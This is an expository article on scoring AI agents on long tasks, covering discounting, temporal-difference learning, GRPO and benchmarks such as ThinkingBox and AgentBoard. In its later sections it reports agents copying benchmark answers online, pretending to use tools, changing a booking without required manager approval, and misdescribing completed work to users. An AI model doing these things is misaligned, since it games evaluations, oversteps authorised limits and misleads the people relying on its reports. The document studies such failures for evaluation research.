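# Discounted and step-level rewards for scoring AI agents on long tasks

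## The credit-assignment problem and the origins of discounting

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result, and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the record of the work so far and writes the next action, such as a command, a search query, or a click on a web page. A task may take anywhere from four or five actions to several hundred. Anyone who trains or compares agents has to give each attempt a numerical score. The score can depend on the final result alone, or it can include points for individual actions, which often shrink as the number of steps grows.

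The tools for step-by-step scoring come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Its vocabulary is decades older than language models but applies to them with little change.

### A ten-step task

Suppose an agent repairs a bug in a small software project in ten steps. A step (or turn) is one action by the agent and the environment's response. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which here means the files, the test programs and the terminal. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. The table shows one such trajectory, with an invented estimate of the agent's chance of success after each step. The estimate before the first step is 0.40.

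| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | Lists the project's files | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Opens the wrong file | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Searches the code for the error message | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 5 | Opens the file the search turned up | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 6 | Runs the failing test and reproduces the bug | 0.70 | +0.05 |
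| 7 | Edits the faulty function | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 8 | Reruns the tests; one still fails | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 9 | Corrects the edit | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 10 | Submits; the hidden tests pass | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The outcome reward is a single score for the final result, given at the end of the trajectory. In this task, it is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. A step-level reward scores an individual step. The designer of this task might give 0.1 for reproducing the bug at step 6, or might penalize every step. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate such a penalty with a maze in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent receives −1 for each time step before it escapes, so the fastest escape earns the highest total.

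The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps acting as it does. When the only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, and there is no discounting, the value of a state is the chance of success from there, so the third column of the table lists values.

Advantage measures how much better an action did, or is expected to do, than some baseline. If agents succeed 40% of the time from the position after step 3, and 60% of the time when they search for the error message next, the search has an advantage of 0.20. The baseline can also be the average outcome across attempts at the whole task. If the agent tries this repair eight times and succeeds in five, the average is 0.625, and each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.375.

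Step 8 shows how a change in value differs from an advantage. The value estimate drops there because the tests found that the repair was broken, but running them was still right, since the agent would otherwise have submitted that repair. An action's advantage is the average change in value over the responses the environment might have given, and a single observed change is a noisy estimate of that average.

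### Minsky's question and Samuel's answer

With only the outcome reward, the return is 1 from both step 9 and step 3, where the agent opened the wrong file. A training rule that reinforces each action in proportion to its return will therefore make the agent a little more likely to open that file next time. This error averages out over many attempts, because trajectories with the detour succeed slightly less often than those without it, but longer tasks require more attempts.

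In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem, the name it still has. He observed that chess, checkers and writing a computer program all have a definite criterion of success, but that each win or loss follows from a vast number of internal decisions. He asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem similarly, as the challenge a learning agent faces in associating actions with their long-term consequences.

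Minsky considered the obvious solution of dividing credit equally, so that each decision in a task with a million decisions would get a millionth of the credit. He said this works in special cases where the components being reinforced are independent enough, but that machines that work this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems. As a cautionary example, he cited a program by Friedberg that was supposed to learn programming on a very simple simulated computer. It generated random 64-instruction programs, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

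Minsky thought the trouble was that a working program succeeds because groups of instructions work together, so credit given to single instructions is misplaced. The bug repair has the same problem on a small scale. The search at step 4 is useless unless the agent opens the file at step 5, and there is no natural way to say which of the two steps deserves credit for finding the bug.

Minsky preferred to define success in a richer and more local way. He quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for any learning over practical time scales, and who proposed reinforcing a subgoal whenever the program achieved the goal above it. Minsky also sketched a device that would learn which signals tended to precede reward and then issue its own reinforcements along the way, without waiting for a trainer. He recognized the risk that such a system's values might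 drift away from anything useful.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, had already used a version of the idea. It scored a board position by adding up features such as mobility, advancement and control of the center, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Playing out whole games to test every adjustment would have taken too long, so the program scored each position twice. The first score came directly from the features. For the second, the program searched several moves ahead, scored the positions it found there, and carried the result back by assuming that both sides would play their best moves. The difference between the two scores, which Samuel called delta, determined which way the program adjusted its weights, so it could learn at every move without waiting for the game to end.

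Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that Samuel's checkers program adjusted earlier scores to match later ones but never tied the last score to who had won. A function that gives every position the same score meets that requirement and is useless. Samuel had included a fixed term for the difference in pieces to discourage such solutions, but the adjustable terms could cancel it. He reported that the program sometimes got worse during long stretches of play against itself, and that he got it improving again by setting its largest weight back to zero. The program was still a success. Minsky put it at average human ability in 1961, while Sutton wrote that it came to rival human masters. But any scheme of intermediate scores can share its weakness, since the scores can be consistent with one another without matching the result.

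### Discounting and the meanings of γ

The return so far has been a plain sum. Reinforcement learning usually works with a weighted one:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward for step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return is the plain sum of rewards when γ = 1 and only the immediate reward when γ = 0. In the bug repair, with γ = 0.95 and a single reward of 1 at step 10, the return is 1 from step 10, 0.95 from step 9, about 0.77 from step 5, and 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, from step 1.

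The mathematical reason for setting γ below 1 is that some processes never end. An agent that keeps a server running indefinitely, and earns 1 for every step without an outage, has an infinite undiscounted return. An agent that keeps the server up only half the time also has an infinite return, so the undiscounted sum doesn't show which agent is better. With γ = 0.95, the first agent's return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and the second's is about 10. Sutton gave the example of the total return on a company's stock, which is never fully determined and may be infinite if the company stays in business. This reason doesn't apply to a task that ends, such as the bug repair, because its sum is finite without discounting.

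Another reason for discounting is that people prefer to get things sooner, which is why money today is worth more than the same sum next year. The reward of 1 that counts for 0.63 when it arrives at step 10 counts for about 0.14 when it arrives at step 40. Whether that ratio is right depends on how much the delay matters to someone, which the formula doesn't account for.

Discounting also reduces noise. Suppose each step's reward has an independent random error with variance σ². Over 200 steps, the undiscounted sum has a variance of 200σ². With γ = 0.95, the variance cannot exceed σ²/(1 − γ²), or about 10σ², however long the trajectory runs. The less noisy return lets the agent train on fewer attempts, but discounting also introduces bias, because the agent learns to give late rewards less weight than its designer does. The noise reduction helps only when rewards arrive during the task. If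 the only reward is an outcome score at the end of a fixed-length task, discounting shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the early steps are no easier to judge.

The remaining reason comes from game theory and involves no impatience at all. Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a model in which two players move through a set of states. In each state both choose a move at the same time. The pair of moves fixes a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next state, and there is always some chance that the game ends there. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through the arithmetic. Let s be the smallest chance of stopping at any step and M the largest possible payment. The game reaches a second step with probability at most 1 − s, a third with probability at most (1 − s)², and so on, so the expected total is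 at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

This is a discounted sum with 1 − s in place of γ. If the chance of stopping is 1 − γ everywhere, a reward k steps away has probability γ^k of arriving, and the discounted return equals the undiscounted total that the agent can expect to collect before the process stops. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) note in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that the discount rate, 1 − γ, can represent either the players' impatience or the probability that the game stops after each stage.

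The stopping interpretation would suit an AI agent whose connection fails at random, or whose user may lose patience and close the window at any moment. It suits a step budget badly. An agent with a limit of 100 steps runs no risk from the limit for the first 99 and is certain to stop at the hundredth, which no constant γ can represent. Shapley's model is more flexible, since the chance of stopping may depend on the state and on the players' moves. A constant γ is the special case where that chance is the same at every step, which gives a simple formula.

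Later game theorists asked what happens as the chance of stopping, or the players' impatience, shrinks to zero. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* took up play that never ends, which Shapley had excluded. Mertens and Neyman proved the general result in the early 1980s, as Attia and Oliu-Barton recount. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the sum becomes a weighted average per stage. As γ approaches 1, the value of the game under this average converges to a limit, which is what the game is worth to sufficiently patient players. For these games, at least, a γ close enough to 1 distorts long-run value very little, though how close it must be depends on how far ahead the consequences lie.

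### The effective horizon

A common rule of thumb for that distance is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. Under the stopping interpretation, it is also the average number of steps before the process ends, counting the first. The table gives the effective horizon for four discount factors, along with the weight of a reward after various delays.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
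|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.005 | under 0.000000001 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. A reward one horizon away has a weight of a little over a third (0.95²⁰ is about 0.36), and in a steady stream of rewards, those beyond the horizon make up about the same share of the total. The table shows how quickly a discount factor that looks close to 1 becomes severe as tasks get longer. At γ = 0.95, the outcome of a ten-step repair keeps most of its weight at the first step, while the outcome of a 200-step task keeps almost none.

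A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a time step. Sutton and Barto note that time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be any successive stages of decision. Language models write their output in tokens, which are fragments of words, and some training systems count each token as an action. A factor of 0.99 per turn gives a horizon of 100 turns, but the same factor applied per token shrinks a reward to less than 1% of its size across a single turn of 500 tokens.

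### Temporal-difference learning

Discounting defines the quantity an agent should learn to predict, but not how the agent learns to predict it or how a result at step 10 changes what the agent does at step 4. The standard answer grew out of Samuel's delta. Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, a learning system built around that delta. The 1988 paper separated the underlying method from any particular system and proved results about it.

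Sutton explained temporal-difference learning with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday, then corrects all the week's forecasts toward what happened. A temporal-difference method raises Monday's forecast on Tuesday, before the outcome is known, because Tuesday's better-informed forecast is higher.

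For an agent the update to the estimated value V of a state is

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α δ_t, where δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

The temporal-difference error, δ_t (delta), is the new estimate minus the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. At step 4 of the repair, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the reward is 0, the value before the step is 0.40 and the value after it is 0.60, so δ is 0.20 and the estimate for the earlier state rises to 0.42. At step 3, where the agent opened the wrong file, δ is −0.05. The detour gets a negative score even though the attempt succeeded, which would not happen with the outcome reward alone.

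The marks in the last column of the first table sum to 0.60, the difference between the starting estimate of 0.40 and the final result of 1. In general, the error of a prediction against the outcome equals the sum of all the later changes in prediction. Sutton used this identity to show that one version of his method makes the same total corrections as a conventional rule that waits for the end. The step-by-step version spreads the computation across the steps and, in many cases, needs only a fraction of the memory.

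Sutton argued that other versions make better corrections than the conventional rule. In his example, a board-game player reaches a position never seen before, which leads to one known from long experience to lose 90% of the time, but the player wins by luck. A method that learns only from outcomes rates the new position as good, because every game in which it occurred was won, while a temporal-difference method rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. An agent can be lucky in the same way when a careless edit happens to pass the tests.

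The argument depends on the later estimate being informative. In the board game, that estimate summarizes long experience. Early in training, or in a state unlike any the agent has met, it may be little better than a guess, which the method then passes back to earlier predictions. Sutton's strongest theorem accordingly covers a finite set of recorded sequences, presented repeatedly, in which the learner can tell the states apart in a precise mathematical sense. There, the one-step version of his method converges to the predictions that would be ideal if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities, while the conventional rule converges to the predictions that best fit the recorded outcomes, which are generally different.

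### Eligibility traces

The one-step update passes credit back slowly. When the hidden tests pass at step 10, only the estimate for the state just before that step changes. The next successful attempt can change the estimate for the state before that, so credit moves back about one step per attempt. Eligibility traces speed this up. The learning program keeps a number, the trace, for each state or action. The trace rises when the agent visits that state or takes that action, and fades a little with every step afterwards. Whenever a temporal-difference error appears, the program corrects the estimate for each state or action in proportion to its trace.

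The rate of fading has two factors, γ and a second number from 0 to 1 called λ (lambda). An action k steps back gets the weight (γλ)^k. To see where the product comes from, one can split the gap between the full return and the current estimate into the errors of the individual steps:

G_t − V(s_t) = δ_t + γ δ_(t+1) + γ² δ_(t+2) + …

This is the discounted form of the identity behind the 0.60 above. The factor γ^k appears because an error k steps later concerns rewards at least k steps away. Multiplying each term by λ^k as well makes distant errors count for less than they do in the exact formula. At λ = 1 the learner uses the full observed return, at λ = 0 it keeps only the first term and relies on its estimate of the next state, and values in between blend the two. The 1988 paper weights changes k steps back by λ^k alone, since most of its problems involve no discounting.

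With γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9, the product is 0.855, and an action ten steps back gets 0.855¹⁰, or about 0.21, of the correction. It would get 0.60 with discounting alone and 0.35 with λ alone. Twenty steps back, the weight is about 0.04. In the bug repair, the final error at step 10 has a weight of 0.86 for the fix at step 9, 0.73 for the test run at step 8, 0.39 for the decisive search at step 4 and 0.33 for the wrong file at step 3.

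Those four numbers don't reflect what the steps contributed. The wrong-file step gets nearly as much credit as the search that found the bug because it came just before the search. Sutton acknowledged this when he compared his methods with a scheme by John Holland that rewards a rule for having triggered other rules. He wrote that temporal-difference methods "assign credit based solely on temporal succession." He also noted that other weightings are possible and may suit particular applications, but that a program can update the exponential one from step to step without storing the past. The exponential form is therefore convenient to compute, but it isn't evidence that the influence of causes fades at that rate.

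The product γλ hides a further difference between γ and λ. Changing γ changes the quantity the agent is learning to predict, so at γ = 0.95 a success 200 steps away is worth almost nothing, however long the agent trains. Changing λ affects only how the agent learns to predict that quantity. If the program stores a separate value for every state, visits each state often enough and reduces its learning rate over time, the estimates converge to the same values whatever λ is. This happens because reward information that a faded trace fails to carry back in one attempt travels back through the stored values over many attempts. A scheme that uses the fading weights without the learned values cannot compensate in this way, so its early actions get less credit.

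### Three things called decay

Writers on agents use "decay" for at least three arrangements, which the bug-repair example can illustrate. Suppose the designer now gives half a point for reproducing the bug, which the agent does at step 6, and half a point for passing the hidden tests, which it does at step 10. Reproducing the bug is then a checkpoint (or milestone), an intermediate condition that can be checked and credited.

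A discounted score gives less weight to rewards that arrive later, measured from the start of the attempt. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an attempt that earns half a point at a checkpoint and half a point at the end can score about 0.70 instead of 1, with 0.39 from the checkpoint and 0.32 from the end.

Backward credit decay gives an action less credit for a result the more steps separate the two. With the same factor of 0.95, step 9 gets 0.475 credit for the final half point and step 1 gets 0.315. The decay sets how much a reward should affect learning about each action. It doesn't change the reward, so the attempt can still score 1. Eligibility traces work this way, as do schemes that pass credit back from each milestone.

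A step-efficiency score falls as the agent uses more steps than a reference path or person. If the agent took ten steps to make a repair that a good programmer would have made in eight, a simple version of the score divides eight by ten and gives 0.8. The score does not depend on when the agent reached a checkpoint or which steps were wasted.

Discounted scores, backward credit decay and step-efficiency scores are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same number when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose an attempt earns a single reward of 1 at step 10, and γ = 0.95. The discounted total is 0.95⁹ = 0.63. Step 1 also receives a credit of 0.63 for the result if γ is the only source of decay, and an efficiency score that takes off 5% for each step after the first would be 0.63 too. Each use rests on different assumptions, so evidence for one does not justify the others. A discounted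 score assumes that later success is worse, and backward decay assumes that closeness in time is a fair guide to cause. A step-efficiency score assumes that extra steps are undesirable and that the reference path is a reasonable one.

### Training an agent and scoring a finished one

Minsky, Samuel and Sutton were all concerned with training, which uses the score to change the agent. After each attempt, a program adjusts the agent's parameters to make well-scored actions more likely, then discards the score. Only comparisons between scores matter here. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and subtracting a baseline from every return, as advantage does, can make learning steadier without changing what the agent should prefer. A designer can also accept a formula that misdescribes the goal if it produces a better agent. The designer can check this independently, for example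 by training with γ = 0.95 and then counting how many bugs the agent repairs.

In evaluation, the agent is already trained, and people use its score to judge which system is better. The score was supposed to be the independent check, so no separate check on it remains. Two of the four reasons for setting γ below 1 are much weaker here. Nearly all test tasks end, so the sum is finite without discounting. Noise is still a problem, but an evaluator can reduce it by running more tasks or repeating them, without changing what the score measures. The other two reasons, the preference for speed and the chance of interruption, depend on the people who will use the agent. An evaluator who discounts should be able to say how much a delay matters to those users or how often their sessions break off, and a γ carried over from training doesn't provide either figure.

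Training and evaluation also differ in how much they need credit assignment. Training on long tasks almost always needs some form of it, because a single outcome reward provides little information about each of hundreds of steps. An evaluator can find out which of two agents repairs more bugs by comparing outcomes alone, and needs to examine the steps only to learn where an agent fails or how far it got.

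Reward shaping is the practice of adding step-level rewards during training to speed up learning. Its standing danger is that the agent changes in response to whatever its designer rewards, including steps that don't bring it closer to the goal. A finished agent does not adjust itself to a score computed afterwards, but its developers may tune the next version to the same published test.

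## The case for scoring only the final result

Outcome-only scoring is the simplest way to avoid rewarding useless steps. An attempt at the bug repair is rewarded only for its outcome, whatever the agent did on the way. The main argument for this is that the person who reported the bug wants working software. Points for finding the right file or reproducing the bug are proxies for that result, and an agent can collect them without fixing the bug.

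Partly finished work may also be worthless or harmful. An agent that cancels a traveler's hotel booking and then fails to make the new one has done half the job and left the traveler without a room. The argument is weaker for work that divides into useful parts. Someone who asked for translations of ten documents and got nine has most of what they wanted, and a score of 0 doesn't reflect that.

Outcome scoring also doesn't favor any particular route. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that must add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. A test could require four tool calls in a fixed order: look up the booking, look up the customer's profile, change the booking, and update the support ticket. But a competent agent might read the ticket first, skip the profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. The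 test would fail these attempts even if the final booking was correct. Checking the booking itself avoids this problem.

### Grading the final database

A program can often check the final result. In customer service, most of what matters is recorded in a database, so the program can compare the records the agent left with the records it should have left. τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, uses this approach. Its agents talk to simulated customers under a written company policy, and the score depends on the state of the database when the conversation ends.

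Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, presented in October, applies the idea to 507 tasks at five fictional organizations: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe how it works. The agent reads and changes company records through software tools. A second language model plays the user and gives out details, such as a booking reference, only when the agent asks. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. At the end, a program runs m checks, each of which returns 1 or 0, and multiplies the results:

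V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

One failed check therefore makes the whole score 0. The main check compares the final database with the expected one, so the agent fails if it leaves out a required change, enters a wrong value, or changes something it shouldn't. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also judges whether the final message meets one or more requirements, such as telling the customer that the quiet room isn't guaranteed. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a similar design for 224 office tasks, with a check of the whole environment for unintended changes.

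The comparison catches failures that are easy to miss. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A grader who looked only for those signs would have passed these attempts. This is good evidence against grading agents on whether they appear to have finished, but not against checkpoints in general, since a checkpoint can also inspect the database.

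Scoring by program has limits. Li and colleagues kept only tasks with a single correct final state, which excludes requests that a reasonable employee could resolve in several ways. Tasks that pass review can still be defective. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) reports that an audit at Microsoft flagged 22 flawed tasks in two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. ThinkingBox tasks are also fairly short. The stronger models make ten to twelve tool calls per attempt, far fewer than the hundreds of steps at which credit assignment becomes hardest.

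### Repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table gives results for five of them, including Qwen3.8-27B, and for a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the team trained further. The counts for the trained version come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's training results.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed on all 20 runs |
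|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.8% | 446 | 107 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra's results on individual tasks are much more consistent. Astra passed 231 tasks on every run and failed 147 on every run, while the figures for Kimi-K3 were only 68 and 31. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of passing each task, the probability of it passing all 20 runs of a given task would be about 2 in 100,000, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it handles reliably. A hotel that wants an agent to change bookings unsupervised should prefer Astra, but a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures might do better with a model like Kimi-K3.

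An evaluator can learn a good deal about reliability from outcome scores without giving credit for individual steps. The measure of repeated success also comes from τ-bench, whose formula for k successes in a row gives a task no credit unless the agent passed it at least k times. With 20 runs and k = 20, only tasks passed in every run count, and the last column shows that count. Li and colleagues report a more generous estimate, which raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power. A task passed 19 times out of 20 then contributes 0.36 instead of 0, and Kimi-K3's repeated success is 17.6% instead of the 13.4% it achieved.

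### How GRPO trains on the final result

The same verdict can serve as a training reward. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models in mathematics. The agent attempts one task several times, and each attempt i gets a final reward R_i. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt by comparing it with the others:

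A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When the agent succeeds in five of eight attempts at the bug repair, each success has an advantage of 0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.48 raises this to about 0.77, and each failure gets about −1.29. If only one of the eight attempts succeeded, it would get 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect.

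Every step of an attempt gets the attempt's advantage. In the ten-step repair, opening the wrong file at step 3 gets 0.77, and so does the search at step 4 that found the bug. The advantage doesn't shrink with a step's distance from the final result, as it would with a discount factor or an eligibility trace. The method separates useful from useless steps only by comparing attempts. If all eight attempts begin by reading the bug report, the five positive advantages and three negative ones cancel, and that step gets no net reinforcement. If the search for the error message occurs mostly in successful attempts, it is reinforced on average.

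Scoring only the final result is crude, but it needs no estimate of the value of each intermediate state. Samuel's checkers program could make its scores consistent with one another even as they became less related to who won. GRPO avoids that particular failure because its only input is the final result.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with the ThinkingBox verdict as the only reward. They used 187 tasks from outside the benchmark and 50 rounds of updates, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, or 7,200 scheduled attempts. Average success on the benchmark rose by nine points, and the number of tasks passed on all 20 runs nearly tripled. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), the November follow-up, describes one of these tasks. A traveler wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. Before training, the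 model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20.

The training made the model more consistent but did not widen the range of tasks it could do. The number of tasks it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, a drop small enough to be chance. It is also unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's announcement describes the benchmark as outside the training distribution, while the code's documentation describes it as new tasks from the same workflow domains.

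### What rare success costs

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because no attempt is above or below the group's mean. The table shows how often this happens with groups of eight, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% |
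| 8% | 51% | under 0.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 43% | 57% |

At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success (0.98⁸ = 0.85), and the computing time spent on them is wasted. A group would need 35 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and each attempt takes a lot of computing time on a task with hundreds of steps. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that a model trained on sparse, delayed outcomes has to work out for itself how a failure should change its behavior.

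Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the ThinkingBox training run by their choice of tasks. They first had the untrained model attempt each candidate task several times, and kept the tasks where its success rate most likely lay between 8% and 90%. During training, they also replaced groups of attempts that all scored the same. Their results therefore show that an outcome reward works well when the agent already succeeds some of the time, but provide little evidence about tasks on which it almost always fails. Designers most want progress rewards for those tasks, and such rewards have improved training in other experiments.

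Evaluation has a similar problem. An agent with a true pass rate of 3% on each task has a 0.97⁴⁶ chance, or about 25%, of scoring zero on a 46-task benchmark. It would tie with an agent that can't do any of the tasks. Ties at zero do occur, for instance on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Pass rates this low are realistic. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, the listed models solve between 3.3% and 30.0%.

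An evaluator can fix much of this by repeating the test. With five runs of all 46 tasks, the same agent's chance of scoring zero falls below one in a thousand, but the evaluation costs five times as much. Repetition doesn't help when the true pass rate is zero. Two agents that never finish a task will both score zero however often they try, even if one regularly gets most of the way and the other stops at the first command.

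### Correct results reached the wrong way

An agent can also reach a correct result through bad work. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome scores miss agents that skip required checks, rely on remembered facts that may be out of date, or pretend to have used a tool. The paper proposes a checklist for each task, which a language model uses to mark whether the agent followed the recommended procedure. The agent's compliance score is the share of items it satisfied, with more weight on the riskier ones.

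The study scored three agents on 20 research questions, both for accuracy and for compliance with the required procedure. One question asked for the total points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in one race. The agent running on GPT-4.1 answered correctly but added up the points without the required code tool, and got 84 out of 100 for compliance. The agent running on GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure almost perfectly and got 97, but gave the wrong answer. Across 15 questions from an existing benchmark, GAIA, the o3-mini agent was slightly more accurate than the GPT-4.1-mini agent, at 40% against 33%, but had a lower compliance score, at 44 against 70. The accuracy gap is a single question, so the ranking means little, but the study does show that a more compliant agent can give a worse answer.

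In a larger study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. They used language models to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks and found more troubling cases. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. The team also found a data leak in a ready-made agent program for τ-bench. The leak invalidated the program's results, so they excluded that program from the analysis.

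Some of these faults count more against outcome scoring than others. Charging the wrong card is a wrong result, and a complete check of the payment records should catch it, as ThinkingBox catches a booking changed without approval. An answer copied from the internet is identical to one the agent worked out, so no check of the answer alone can detect the copying. Such a check can also miss an answer that is right by luck. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries, and they warn that a wrong query can still return the right output. For example, a query that should be restricted to French customers but isn't will give the right answer as long as every customer in the test database is French. In 477 of ThinkingBox's tasks, an agent that makes the correct changes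 and then misdescribes them to the user still passes.

Defenders of outcome scoring can reply that an evaluator should report such faults separately, without changing the score. Gritta and colleagues themselves keep compliance separate from accuracy. If the two were blended, a careful agent with a wrong answer could score the same as a careless agent with a right one, and which agent people would prefer depends on the job. Blending would also bring back the preference for one route, since it is debatable whether an agent that adds five small numbers correctly should lose marks for not using a calculator. The evaluator should still void an attempt that involved cheating, because a copied answer is no evidence of ability.

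The reply is persuasive for evaluation but weaker for training, where the agent learns only from the reward. GRPO gives a skipped check in a successful attempt the same positive advantage as every other step, and reporting skipped checks separately doesn't change that. A designer can keep a single final score and set it to 0 whenever a forbidden action appears in the log, but this requires a reliable detector. Gritta and colleagues found that the language model's marks on the GAIA questions agreed with human marks 97.6% of the time for the GPT-4.1 agent. At that rate, if errors are independent, about a quarter of twelve-item checklists would contain at least one wrong mark.

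## The case for crediting checkpoints reached

Points for checkpoints let an evaluator distinguish between agents that always score 0 on the final result. Suppose two such agents attempt the repair task. One reproduces the bug, finds the faulty function and writes a repair that passes the project's own tests but fails the hidden ones, while the other lists the files and stops.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum with no discounting. If checkpoint k has weight w_k, and r_k is the agent's result on it from 0 to 1, the score is

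R = (w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_K r_K) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K)

The repair could have four checkpoints of equal weight: reproducing the bug, finding the faulty function, passing the project's tests and passing the hidden tests. The first agent would score 0.75 and the second 0. An agent that reproduces the bug at step 60 gets the same 0.25 as one that does it at step 6, so later success isn't treated as worse. Scoring this way also requires no credit assignment, because the score depends only on what the agent achieved, regardless of which steps achieved it.

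The evidence in this section concerns evaluation. Researchers also use changes in progress as training rewards, which raises problems of its own.

### AgentBoard and TheAgentCompany

In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this kind called the progress rate. Their benchmark has 1,013 environments in nine families, including household chores, text adventures, online shopping and spreadsheets. For many of them, the team wrote a sequence of subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Each subgoal is worth a quarter, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. In tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, a program instead measures how closely the current state matches the goal.

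Either way, the progress rate at step t is the highest value the agent has reached so far. For tasks with subgoals, the formula is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × [f(s_i, g_1) + … + f(s_i, g_K)]

where f is 1 if the state s_i meets the subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an agent can't earn the same progress twice, but it also loses nothing if it later undoes its work.

The progress rate separated models that success rates barely distinguished. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their average progress was 18.9% and 24.6%. To check the measure, four members of the team rated 60 attempts in each of eight task families without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 in every family. But the raters came from the team that had defined the subgoals, so the result mainly shows that the progress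 rate matches the team's idea of progress. It doesn't show that users would value a half-finished task half as much as a finished one.

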